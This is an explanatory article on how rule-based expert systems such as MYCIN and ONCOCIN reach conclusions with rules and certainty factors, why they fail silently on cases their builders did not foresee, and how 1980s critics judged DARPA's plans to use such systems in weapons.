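# Why rule-based expert systems struggle with unanticipated events, and how the limits claimed for them in the 1980s have held up

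## How does a rule-based expert system reach a conclusion?

An expert system is a computer program that applies explicitly written specialist knowledge, usually as rules, to a narrow class of problems, such as choosing a drug for an infection or checking that a computer order has all its parts. A group at Stanford University began one of the earliest, the chemistry program DENDRAL, in the mid-1960s. In the early 1970s the same group started MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics. The computer scientist Allen Newell later called MYCIN the "granddaddy" of expert systems, though he acknowledged that its makers would give DENDRAL that place (Newell, *Foreword* to a book on MYCIN). By the 1980s promoters were proposing such systems for weapons, power plants and hospitals. Critics and some of the builders warned that the programs would fail in situations nobody had foreseen. Their warning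 was based on how the programs work, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

### Rules, memory and engine

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base contains the rules and facts that the system reasons from, and the inference engine selects and applies the rules. The system also keeps a memory of facts about the current case, which starts almost empty and fills up as the system runs.

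Most of the knowledge takes the form of production rules, which are if-then statements. When a rule's conditions match the facts held in memory, the program carries out the rule's action, which is usually to add another fact. The developers put all the medical knowledge in the rules and kept it separate from the engine that applies them, so that they could change a rule without changing the engine.

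A knowledge engineer interviews specialists and writes their knowledge down as rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, advise the engineer to watch specialists solve real cases rather than rely on their descriptions of how they do it. The engineer then works through more cases by following the draft rules to the letter, while the specialist points out missing steps. They warn that, at first, every case will expose something important that the draft left out. The finished knowledge base therefore depends heavily on which cases the engineer and the specialist thought to try.

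### Four rules, run forwards and backwards

These four rules are a simplified imitation of MYCIN's rules for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. They leave out degrees of certainty for now.

- Rule 1: if the patient has a persistent headache and a stiff neck, then the infection is meningitis.
- Rule 2: if the infection is meningitis and most white cells in the spinal fluid are neutrophils (the kind that gathers in bacterial infections), then the infection is bacterial.
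- Rule 3: if the infection is bacterial and the patient caught it in hospital, then *E. coli* is a likely cause.
- Rule 4: if the infection is bacterial and the patient has serious burns, then *Pseudomonas* is a likely cause.

Suppose the memory holds four facts: a persistent headache, a stiff neck, mostly neutrophils in the spinal fluid, and an infection caught in hospital. In forward chaining, the engine starts from these facts and applies any rule whose conditions they meet.

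| Pass | Rule that matches | What the remaining rules lack | Fact added to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1 | Rule 2 lacks meningitis; rules 3 and 4 lack a bacterial infection | The infection is meningitis |
| 2 | Rule 2 | Rules 3 and 4 lack a bacterial infection | The infection is bacterial |
| 3 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 lacks burns | *E. coli* is a likely cause |
| 4 | None | Rule 4 lacks burns | None, and the run ends |

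In backward chaining, the engine starts from a hypothesis and works towards the facts that would establish it. This time the memory is empty and the hypothesis is that *E. coli* is a likely cause.

| Step | To be established | Rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *E. coli* is a likely cause | Rule 3 | The rule needs a bacterial infection, so that becomes the next goal |
| 2 | The infection is bacterial | Rule 2 | The rule needs meningitis, so that becomes the next goal |
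| 3 | The infection is meningitis | Rule 1 | No rule concludes anything about headaches or necks, so the program asks the user; both answers are yes and rule 1 matches |
| 4 | The infection is bacterial | Rule 2 | The program asks about the spinal fluid; the answer completes rule 2 |
| 5 | *E. coli* is a likely cause | Rule 3 | The program asks where the patient caught the infection; the answer completes rule 3 |

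Both runs use the same three rules and reach the same conclusion, but they gather information differently. In the backward run, the user answers only questions that bear on the hypothesis, so the question about burns never comes up. If the engine tested for *Pseudomonas* next, the user would only have to answer that question. MYCIN works mainly backwards, which suits a consultation with a busy doctor. In either direction, the program can reach only the conclusions that somebody wrote into the "then" half of a rule.

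### Putting numbers on doubt

Medical rules are rarely as firm as these four. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the specialists who supplied MYCIN's first rules, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to". The developers therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, a number that expresses how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. It runs from −1 (disproved) through 0 (no evidence, or evidence that balances out) to +1 (certain). *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) reproduces a typical rule: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

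The conditions of a rule may be uncertain too. MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among them and multiplies it by the rule's certainty factor. If three conditions have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 and the rule's factor is 0.8, the conclusion has a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. MYCIN treats a condition with a certainty of 0.2 or below as not met.

Often two rules support the same conclusion. If the first gives it a certainty of a and the second a certainty of b, both positive, the combined certainty is

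a + b(1 − a).

With 0.6 and 0.5 this comes to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half the gap between 0.6 and full certainty. The order of the rules makes no difference. The total never passes 1, but it rises quickly, so that ten rules of 0.2 each combine to give 0.89.

The way certainty climbed as findings were added worried people inside the project. William Clancey, then a student working on MYCIN, argued in a 1976 message that nobody could weigh a fact independently of everything else about the patient. Six findings might each point weakly to a fungus, yet a specialist who saw all six together might find the combination senseless and want to know why an earlier doctor had prescribed a certain drug. The formula adds up the six and reports a fungus without checking whether they make sense together.

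Conflicting evidence caused a separate problem. The program originally subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it, so a single opposing rule of 0.8 could reduce the combined score of eight or nine supporting rules from 0.999 to 0.199, just under the threshold of 0.2. Bill van Melle, another member of the project, changed the formula in about 1977, and the same evidence then gave 0.99.

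In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors mattered by rounding them to coarser and coarser scales and rerunning ten meningitis cases. When the only values allowed were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the program recommended the same treatment in nine cases. With only 0, 1/2 and 1, it did so in seven, although its list of suspected organisms changed in nine. One drug often covers several organisms, which hides many errors, but the result also suggests that MYCIN's performance depended more on the content of its rules than on the arithmetic. Certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the theoretical and practical limits of certainty factors and recommended belief networks, a similar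 representation with a firm basis in probability theory.

### A consultation with MYCIN, and a blind test

MYCIN's task was to decide whether and how to treat a patient with a serious bacterial infection, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. It interviewed the user through typed questions. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a 43-question session about a 34-year-old man with meningitis, a real Stanford patient whose doctors did not use the program to treat him. The user could reply "unknown", attach a certainty from 1 to 10 to an answer, or type WHY. Question 35 asked whether the man had caught the infection in hospital. When the user typed WHY, the program printed the rule that had prompted the question. Five of the rule's six conditions already held, and if the sixth did too, the rule would give *E. coli* a certainty of 0.75. The program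 had already given a bacterial infection a certainty of 0.98, and after the user answered "yes" it recorded 0.74 for *E. coli*, which is 0.98 × 0.75, rounded. The session ended with a list of four organisms to guard against and a recommendation of ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses based on the patient's weight.

A rule-based system's vocabulary is the set of objects, properties and values that its rules can mention. In 1975, MYCIN's vocabulary included 65 clinical properties, and for most of them the developers had fixed in advance what would count as an answer: yes or no, a number, or an item from a list. A user could type two question marks at any prompt to see every answer that the program could recognise.

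MYCIN's developers first evaluated its advice on blood infections, but the results were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, reports a blinded test the developers then arranged for meningitis. The chapter *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* presents an edited version of the paper. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth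 set. Eight outside specialists who had published on meningitis then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and in a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most judges approved, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
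| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

No human scored higher than MYCIN's 65%, and the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. Scores were low because the cases were hard and the judges often disagreed with one another. MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. In the three cases it failed, it had prescribed penicillin alone where at least half of the judges wanted a broader choice or a second drug. These results suggest that MYCIN performed at the level of good specialists on this task, which was remarkable for 1979.

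Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation. The test also left out the program's advice on further diagnostic tests, and because nobody used the program on a ward, the test could not show whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost, or whether patients would do better. The choice and preparation of cases matter more for the question of unforeseen events. Every patient had infectious meningitis, the disease for which the developers had just written the rules, and someone had already condensed each case into a tidy summary. The result therefore does not show how the program would handle a patient whose illness the rules did not cover.

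### Narrow scope and shallow rules

Bobrow and colleagues say that expert systems often succeed because of that restriction to a narrow field. In a small field the engine can try every possible answer. Stefik and colleagues estimate that at 25 milliseconds per candidate it can try about 3.6 million in a day, which is not many for tasks such as design or planning. A small field also gives specialists some hope of writing down most of what matters. MYCIN had 200 rules for blood infections in 1975 and about 500 once it also covered meningitis, so adding one more disease took about 300 rules. Within its field the program had advantages over a doctor. For example, Yu and colleagues point out that it never overlooked a rare disease once somebody had added it.

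Based on this experience, Bobrow and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that take a specialist an hour or two and come up routinely. They consider problems that arise once in six months unsuitable, because these yield too few test cases and the cases have too little in common. They call problems that require much common-sense knowledge, which people share but specialists rarely state, "a tar pit that should be avoided". By these standards, a rare emergency was a bad subject for an expert system.

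The kind of knowledge mattered as well as the amount. Bobrow and colleagues called MYCIN a shallow system because its rules linked symptoms to diseases in short chains, and it had no model of how a disease produces symptoms or how a drug cures it. They contrasted it with Sophie, a research program that reasoned from first principles about how a device works and predicted what it should do. If the device behaved differently, Sophie traced the difference to a part that might be broken. Deep systems like Sophie were too slow for practical use in 1986, and Bobrow and colleagues recommended shallow ones for most applications.

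One of MYCIN's rules shows what shallow rules leave out. If a meningitis patient has serious burns, the rule gives a certainty of 0.5 that *Pseudomonas* is among the causes. Other organisms also infect burned patients, but according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the developers gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it often kills and most common antibiotics do not work against it. The 0.5 therefore combines how likely the organism is with how dangerous it is and how hard it is to treat, and the rule doesn't record these factors separately. If a new drug made *Pseudomonas* easy to cure, a doctor who knew the reasons for the extra weight would reduce it, but MYCIN would keep using 0.5 until somebody edited the rule.

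## What happens when a case arrives that the rules did not anticipate?

Computer scientists in the 1980s often described expert systems as brittle. John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, used the word to mean that the programs are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't detect their own limitations. He took most of his examples from the medical program MYCIN. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, a proposal for a very large store of common-sense knowledge, considered brittleness a problem of all large software, which has difficulty with problems its builders did not foresee. For the user, brittleness means that performance drops sharply just outside the intended scope, usually without warning.

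An unanticipated case is one that the builders did not provide for in the system's rules or vocabulary. The system can fail on such a case in five ways, only one of which reliably produces a message.

| What goes wrong | What the program does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not recognise the input | Rejects the answer | An error message |
| No rule matches | Adds no fact to memory | A missing answer, or an ordinary answer from other rules |
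| A rule matches, but a fact outside the vocabulary makes it wrong | Gives the usual advice | An ordinary answer |
| Two rules interact badly | Uses whichever rule it tries first, or counts the same evidence twice | An ordinary answer |
| A rule has gone out of date | Gives advice that used to be right | An ordinary answer |

### Input that the program does not recognise

MYCIN was finished before doctors understood Legionnaires' disease or the bacterium that causes it. McCarthy (1986) reports in *Expert Systems and Common Sense* that the program returned "unrecognized response" when a user entered a new bacterium or said that the patient was dead.

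McCarthy explains these replies by listing what MYCIN could hold information about: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It had no information about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It covered patients only in a limited sense, because it took information about one patient at a time and never compared two.

A doctor who sees an error message at least knows to look elsewhere. But a doctor who typed "unknown" to get past the question would receive advice that did not account for the new bacterium, after seeing the warning only briefly in the middle of a long session.

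### Gaps between the rules

ONCOCIN, a later Stanford program, advised doctors at a cancer clinic on chemotherapy. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules for errors while the developers were still writing them. In one example, it checked the rules for the dose of the drug Cytoxan, which depended on three yes-or-no conditions: whether the patient's blood counts called for a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Blood counts called for a reduction in four of the eight possible combinations, and two of those four had no rule. Other runs revealed missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked.

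A doctor would easily notice a missing dose. But ONCOCIN also had default rules, which supplied the usual value when no other rule applied. When a default rule filled a gap, the doctor still got a dose and could not tell from the number whether anyone had considered that combination of circumstances.

A gap can also go unnoticed because rules for other conclusions still match the case. Clancey (1982) notes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that a head injury strongly predisposes a patient to infection by organisms from the skin. The four simplified meningitis rules in the previous section don't mention head injuries. If a patient with a head injury catches bacterial meningitis in hospital, rule 3 still matches and the program reports *E. coli*, exactly as it would for a patient with no injury.

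### Rules that match when they should not

In McCarthy's best-known example, a user tells MYCIN that the patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, and the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy says the tetracycline would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before that. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, explains that while the antibiotic is working, the damaged intestines lose so much fluid that the patient is likely to die. MYCIN matched treatments to the answers it received and did not predict what would happen to the patient. The doctors who supplied its rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but nobody had put that reasoning into the program.

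*Major Lessons from This Work*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, suggests why the program rejected a new bacterium but accepted the cholera bacterium. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms and needed data on each one's sensitivity to each drug, but its rules linked only 25 of them directly to evidence about the patient. The cholera bacterium was probably one of the other 95. If so, MYCIN had enough information to pick a drug that kills the organism, but no rules about the illness.

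Cholera was outside MYCIN's intended scope of blood infections and meningitis, so the example does not show that the program was bad at its job. McCarthy thought it did reasonably well if the user had common sense and understood its limitations, and that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. The specialists he asked disagreed about whether that was enough. Some would have accepted selling MYCIN to doctors if someone kept it up to date, while others thought it nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limitations. The cholera advice looked just like advice on meningitis, so a user who did not already know the program's scope could not learn it from the output.

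The same failure can occur within the intended scope. One of MYCIN's rules prohibits tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey explains that the drug binds to growing bone and discolours the permanent teeth, and people don't want black teeth. Like MYCIN's rule about burns, this one leaves out the reasons, so the program would apply it whether the child had a mild infection or was dying. A doctor could break the rule, because the infection might kill the child and tetracycline won't. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that as a student he labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later decided that it would have been more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

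Builders can write exceptions into a rule if they think of them. For example, a rash of tiny spots called petechiae normally points to *Neisseria* bacteria, but leukaemia can cause the same rash. MYCIN's rule therefore requires that the patient has the rash and does not have leukaemia. It also excludes patients who have a different rash alongside the first, because that makes a virus more likely. If the rash had some other cause that no one had thought to exclude, the rule would still match and the program would add to the evidence for *Neisseria*.

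### Rules that interact badly or go out of date

Rules that are sensible on their own can also cause trouble together. In the check on Cytoxan doses, two rules applied to the same combination of conditions but gave different doses. ONCOCIN stopped trying rules once one had supplied a value, so the dose would depend on which rule it tried first, and the doctor would see no sign of the conflict.

Duplicate rules did little harm in ONCOCIN, which used no certainty factors, but they make a system like MYCIN, which did use them, count the same evidence twice. A rule with a certainty factor of 0.5 gives its conclusion a certainty of 0.5. If somebody adds the same rule again under another rule number, the certainty becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A rule that repeats another with one extra condition has a similar effect, although Suwa and colleagues note that specialists sometimes write such rules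 on purpose to give a special case slightly more weight. Their checker therefore displayed possible errors and left the decision to a specialist.

Rules can also become outdated. MYCIN's developers stopped work on its infectious disease rules in 1978, so somebody would have had to revise them to cover any later test, diagnosis or antibiotic. If a bacterium on the program's list became resistant to a drug, the stored sensitivity would be wrong and the program would keep recommending the drug. It would not show the error message that it produced for bacteria missing from the list.

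The other half of McCarthy's definition concerns updating the rules, which was harder than their simple form suggested. Clancey reports that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify. When he and his colleagues reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original writers to work out what the rules were for. Some terms had changed meaning as the program grew. "Significance", for instance, had come to cover both evidence of an infection and a culture free of contamination. The program still gave correct answers, but anyone who wanted to change a rule about significance first had to find out which meaning its writer had intended.

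### Why a certainty factor gives no warning

The certainty factor often doesn't drop when a case falls outside the program's field, because it applies only to the hypotheses on the program's list. The program doesn't calculate a separate number for whether the case belongs to that field.

MYCIN's rule 543 applies to a patient with bacterial meningitis who is taking corticosteroids, which weaken the immune system, when the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial. The rule gives *E. coli* a certainty of 0.4, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* 0.2 and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* 0.1. If the program has already given bacterial meningitis a certainty of 0.9 and the other conditions are certain, it multiplies each figure by 0.9 and records 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09.

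Now suppose the real cause is a bacterium that is not among the 120 on the list. The patient still has bacterial meningitis and still takes corticosteroids, so the program receives the same answers to its questions and produces the same three numbers. They add up to 0.63, but the program does not assign the remaining 0.37 to organisms missing from its list.

The system can even assign a high certainty to the wrong illness. If an unlisted illness shares several symptoms with a listed one, each shared symptom counts in favour of the listed one. Three rules that respond to those symptoms, each with a certainty of 0.4, would together give it a certainty of 0.78. Low numbers are more likely when a case resembles nothing on the list, and a careful user might take them as a hint that the illness is unlisted. But they are only weak evidence of this, because an ordinary case with few test results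 also produces low numbers.

MYCIN's developers knew that their method depended on a complete list. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends the method for problems that builders can define in a "closed world", meaning one where a vocabulary of reasonable size covers everything relevant. This is good advice for choosing a task, but it doesn't help the program detect during a consultation that the assumption has failed.

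### How many cases can the rules cover?

Rules can leave many cases uncovered. For example, if a system asks about 20 findings, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations.

If a system records 20 yes-or-no findings, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A rule with ten conditions fixes ten of the findings and leaves the other ten free, so it matches 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A hundred such rules with no overlap would cover 102,400 combinations, or about 10% of the total, and the other 90% would match no rule.

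Shortening the rules leaves fewer cases that no rule matches, but more cases in which a rule matches when it should not. A rule with only five conditions matches 32,768 combinations of findings, so 32 non-overlapping rules of that length would cover every combination. But each rule would ignore 15 of the 20 findings, any of which might make its advice wrong.

The figure of 10% is also misleading as a measure of everyday performance. Some combinations never occur. Suwa and colleagues mention pregnant men and alcoholic infants, which their checker could not rule out unless it was told they were impossible. More importantly, the combinations that do occur are not equally common. Suppose each of the 20 findings is present in 5% of patients, independently of the others. About 92% of patients will then have no more than two findings. Only 211 combinations fit that description (one with no findings,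 20 with one and 190 with two), so a system with one rule for each would cover about 92% of patients with only 0.02% of the possible combinations.

The other 8% of patients are spread over more than a million combinations, nearly all of them very rare. In practice, findings are not independent, since one illness or equipment fault can cause many of them at once, so the true percentages would differ between fields. This is also why the rules tend not to cover emergencies, in which several things go wrong together in a combination few people have seen before.

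Testing on ordinary cases would reveal little of this. If the builders tried their 211 rules on 200 randomly chosen patients, they could expect about 15 patients to have three or more findings, and there are 1,048,365 such combinations. They might write 15 more rules, but they would still have seen almost none of the rare cases. Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors, so they wanted a program to check the rules directly.

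### When the decisive fact has no word

Checking the rules directly can reveal that a combination of existing terms has no rule, but not that a term is missing. The ONCOCIN checker found missing rules by listing every combination of the conditions in the existing rules. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a similar program, CHECK, which also looked for rules that lead back to themselves and for conditions that could never be met. The methods in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* have the same limit, because they detect each kind of error only from the form of the expressions in the knowledge base.

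Clancey gives the example of *Coccidioides*, a fungus that lives in the soil of California's San Joaquin Valley and can cause meningitis. Doctors would normally suspect it in people who had been to the valley. Then cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, and newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the fungus there. *Tempest From Tehachapi Takes Toll or Coccidioides Conveyed Aloft and Afar* (Pappagianis and Einstein, 1978) describes what was probably the same event, a storm that blew through Kern County, at the southern end of the valley, on 20 December 1977. Most of the resulting infections it reports became apparent in early and mid-January, and many of the patients lived well to the north and west of the county.

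Clancey says that such a case "violates all the rules", although the basic mechanism of the disease had not changed. People still caught it from the fungus, but the fungus reached them by a different route. A specialist who understands how the disease spreads can take a windstorm into account. A rule based on whether the patient has visited the valley would make the correct diagnosis seem less likely.

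Suppose two patients in January 1978 have the same symptoms and test results. Neither has been to the valley, but the storm has covered one patient's town with dust and missed the other's. If the program has no term for the storm or for exposure to its dust, both patients will answer every question the same way, so the program must give them the same advice, whatever its rules are. If they need different advice, it will be wrong about at least one of them. Adding rules that use the existing terms would not help, and even a system that covered all 1,048,576 combinations in the earlier example would have the same problem.

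To tell the two patients apart, somebody first has to realise that the wind matters. Somebody then has to add a term for the dust, write a question about it and decide which existing rules it affects. One extra yes-or-no finding doubles the number of combinations to 2,097,152.

A program that learned from experience would face the same obstacle if its vocabulary stayed fixed. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of his 1984 lecture, McCarthy described Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned by adjusting numerical settings. Some good play depended on recognising a certain kind of strategic situation, and no combination of settings could produce that play. McCarthy concluded that a program must be able to represent a new behaviour before it can learn it.

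## What was promised for expert systems in weapons and other dangerous work, and what was delivered?

By 1984, when McCarthy gave his lecture on common sense, Japan and the United States had both committed large sums to building expert systems far bigger than MYCIN. The American planners wanted these systems mainly for combat and expected them to help in unforeseen situations, the kind MYCIN handled worst.

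### Japan's project and the American response

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a programme to develop intelligent computers, at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Rosenberg (1988) notes in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* that Japan invited other countries to cooperate, but they started their own projects instead. The Japanese project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost more than $400 million. Its best-known targets concerned speed and size, such as a machine that could perform at least 100 million logical inferences per second. The engineers built fast parallel computers, but few people outside the project wanted them.

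Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the DENDRAL project, and the writer Pamela McCorduck publicised the Japanese plans in a 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would become the main source of national wealth, and that the United States needed a comparable effort to keep its lead in computing. In June 1983 Feigenbaum told a House of Representatives committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable", according to the Mediagust blog post *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019).

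Fear of Japan helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, win support for a programme called Strategic Computing, according to *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020). Congress would pay only if DARPA set concrete objectives and milestones. DARPA's first draft of the plan, in May 1983, presented military uses as a possible benefit of general computing research. Officials then rewrote it so that military uses came first and determined which research to fund.

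Salisbury warns against reading too much into such documents, because their writers were competing for money. For their history *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) asked people at the agency to name one truthful document from the programme. They could not think of any, according to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book.

### DARPA's plan for dealing with surprise

DARPA's final plan, *Strategic Computing*, is dated 28 October 1983 and budgets $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986. *Strategic Computing* makes its case with a story about a computer-controlled radar in a recent, unnamed war. The radar tracked aircraft automatically, and the enemy owned the same model. Four enemy aircraft would come over the horizon together and then split in four directions. The radar would aim at the midpoint between them, jitter and lose all four.

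The forces in the field understood the problem but could not change the program. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and fly it out, which took several days even when they rushed. DARPA's planners considered expert systems a better basis for such equipment because people could change the knowledge base quickly and the program could explain its reasoning.

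This would have shortened the repair but not prevented the first failure. Somebody would still have had to lose the aircraft, work out why, and think of a better response. If the radar's rules could refer only to the position and speed of single targets, nobody could write a rule about a group that splits up until a programmer had added the idea of a group. Clancey's experience with MYCIN also suggests that soldiers would have found it hard to change rules somebody else had written.

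DARPA's planners were also confident about common-sense knowledge, writing that the methods for putting practical knowledge, common sense and expert knowledge into programs "have solidified and are now finding wide application". McCarthy in 1984 and Bobrow and colleagues in 1986 did not share this confidence.

### Three military applications

DARPA chose one application for each of the armed services. The table shows what each system was meant to do and how it was meant to handle unexpected events.

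| Application | Main tasks | Provision for the unexpected | Estimated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Cross up to 50 km of country without a driver, at up to 60 km/h, and report on targets | Find a way round unanticipated obstacles and correct its own map | 6,500 |
| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | Take over routine cockpit tasks, detect developing faults and advise on tactics | Accept frequent updates on enemy tactics and share some of what it learns with other aircraft | Several thousand just to monitor the basic flight systems |
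| Battle management (Navy) | Infer what the enemy intends, then propose, simulate and explain courses of action for a carrier group | Compare events with the simulation, signal when the plan needs changing, and revise its own rules after each phase of a battle | 20,000 |

Unlike MYCIN, the battle management system would have made predictions, so it could at least detect when events departed from them. But it would have to produce the new plan from the same rules and vocabulary that had led to the wrong prediction. It might also miss an unexpected event that didn't change anything it measured.

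The plan called for expert systems much larger and faster than existing ones. DARPA estimated that the average expert system in 1983 had 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 per second. The land vehicle needed 7,000 per second, and the long-term goal was a system with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 per second.

Writing the rules was a large task in itself. *ARPA and SCI* puts the work on MYCIN's first 475 rules at 20 person-years. At that pace, the Navy's 20,000 rules would take about 840 person-years. DARPA hoped to work much faster with tools that would take in knowledge directly from specialists, text and data, but it still had to develop those tools.

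The vehicle also needed computer vision. A university robot of the time, steering down a corridor with obstacles, needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved. DARPA wanted a vision system by 1992 that could do reconnaissance in changing surroundings, and estimated that this would require computers about a million times faster than that robot's.

Beyond the three applications, the planners mentioned defence against nuclear missiles as a possible later use and called it "an extremely stressing example". The military would have so little time that it would have to rely almost completely on automated systems, while the factors affecting each decision would be very complex and unpredictable.

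### Doubts among AI researchers

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in August 1984 on whether people expected too much of the field. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened with a worst case in which the autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation project comes to nothing, every start-up fails and money for AI research disappears. He said some people called this an "AI Winter". He did not think it likely, but he wanted researchers to take steps to prevent it.

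The criticism most relevant to DARPA's plan came from B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, who complained that people looked at a few working systems and assumed they needed only more of the same on faster machines: "Let's run 30,000 rules." He thought researchers had only weak theories of knowledge and even weaker ones of how to use it, and that nobody had properly described what the existing methods could and could not do. If he was right, faster computers alone would not make a system with 30,000 rules useful.

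An audience member asked for examples of expert systems in service. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (a different McDermott) had built a well-known one that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. He said the company had four or five others in use and named several systems elsewhere, but he did not know how much their owners used them or what they saved.

The panel worried mainly about AI's reputation and funding. None of the speakers discussed what would happen if an expert system failed in battle.

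### The case against using expert systems in weapons

Three members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, assessed DARPA's plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. Salisbury quotes their description of the plan as a mixture of "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism, and a common if regrettable tendency to exaggerate". Their main objection, which would have held even if the programme had met its targets, was that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations their designers did not anticipate. They argued that nobody should therefore let AI systems make decisions when a mistake could be catastrophic.

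The critics' standard example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when a new American missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated what looked like a large missile attack on North America. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway, and its designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon. Smith retold the story in a 1985 paper, *The Limits of Correctness*. The AI researcher Terry Winograd, another member of the group, also used it. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, he believed that expert systems greatly increased the potential for such errors.

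The Thule incident shows the same weakness as Clancey's windstorm example, in which the program had no term for the fact that mattered. The officers at the warning centre could use facts that the radar did not measure, such as Khrushchev's whereabouts, which a designer would have been unlikely to include in a radar program. They could also take a few minutes to think about the alarm, which a fully automatic defence would not have allowed. Thule did not use an expert system, however, so the incident cannot show that rules are worse than ordinary programs.

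David Parnas, a software engineer and a consultant to the US Navy, applied a similar argument to missile defence. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's project to protect the country from nuclear missiles. He published his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The initiative was separate from Strategic Computing, but some of its supporters hoped that AI would solve its software problems.

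Parnas thought that no known method could produce trustworthy software for this job, and he considered rule-based programs especially unsuitable. He said that the rules of thumb their builders collect from people turn out to be incomplete, inconsistent and inaccurate. The builders then add a rule whenever they find a case the existing rules do not handle, and end up with a program whose behaviour is hard to understand or predict.

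Bobrow and colleagues also recommended adding rules case by case, but only for routine tasks that supply plenty of cases. Nobody could collect cases of nuclear attack, and after a real attack there might be no chance to add the missing rule.

### Why nobody could run a realistic test

Parnas and the 1984 assessment both raised the practical objection that the military could not test these systems under the conditions for which it wanted them. It could stage an exercise or simulate an attack, but the test's designers would have to decide what the enemy did. If they had thought of a tactic, they could usually write rules for it too. The tactics most likely to defeat the system were the ones missing from both the rules and the test.

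Running more tests does not remove this problem. Suppose a system handles 300 simulated attacks without a failure. A system that failed in 1% of attacks would have only about a 5% chance of getting through all 300, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The engineers could therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 1%, but only for attacks like the simulated ones.

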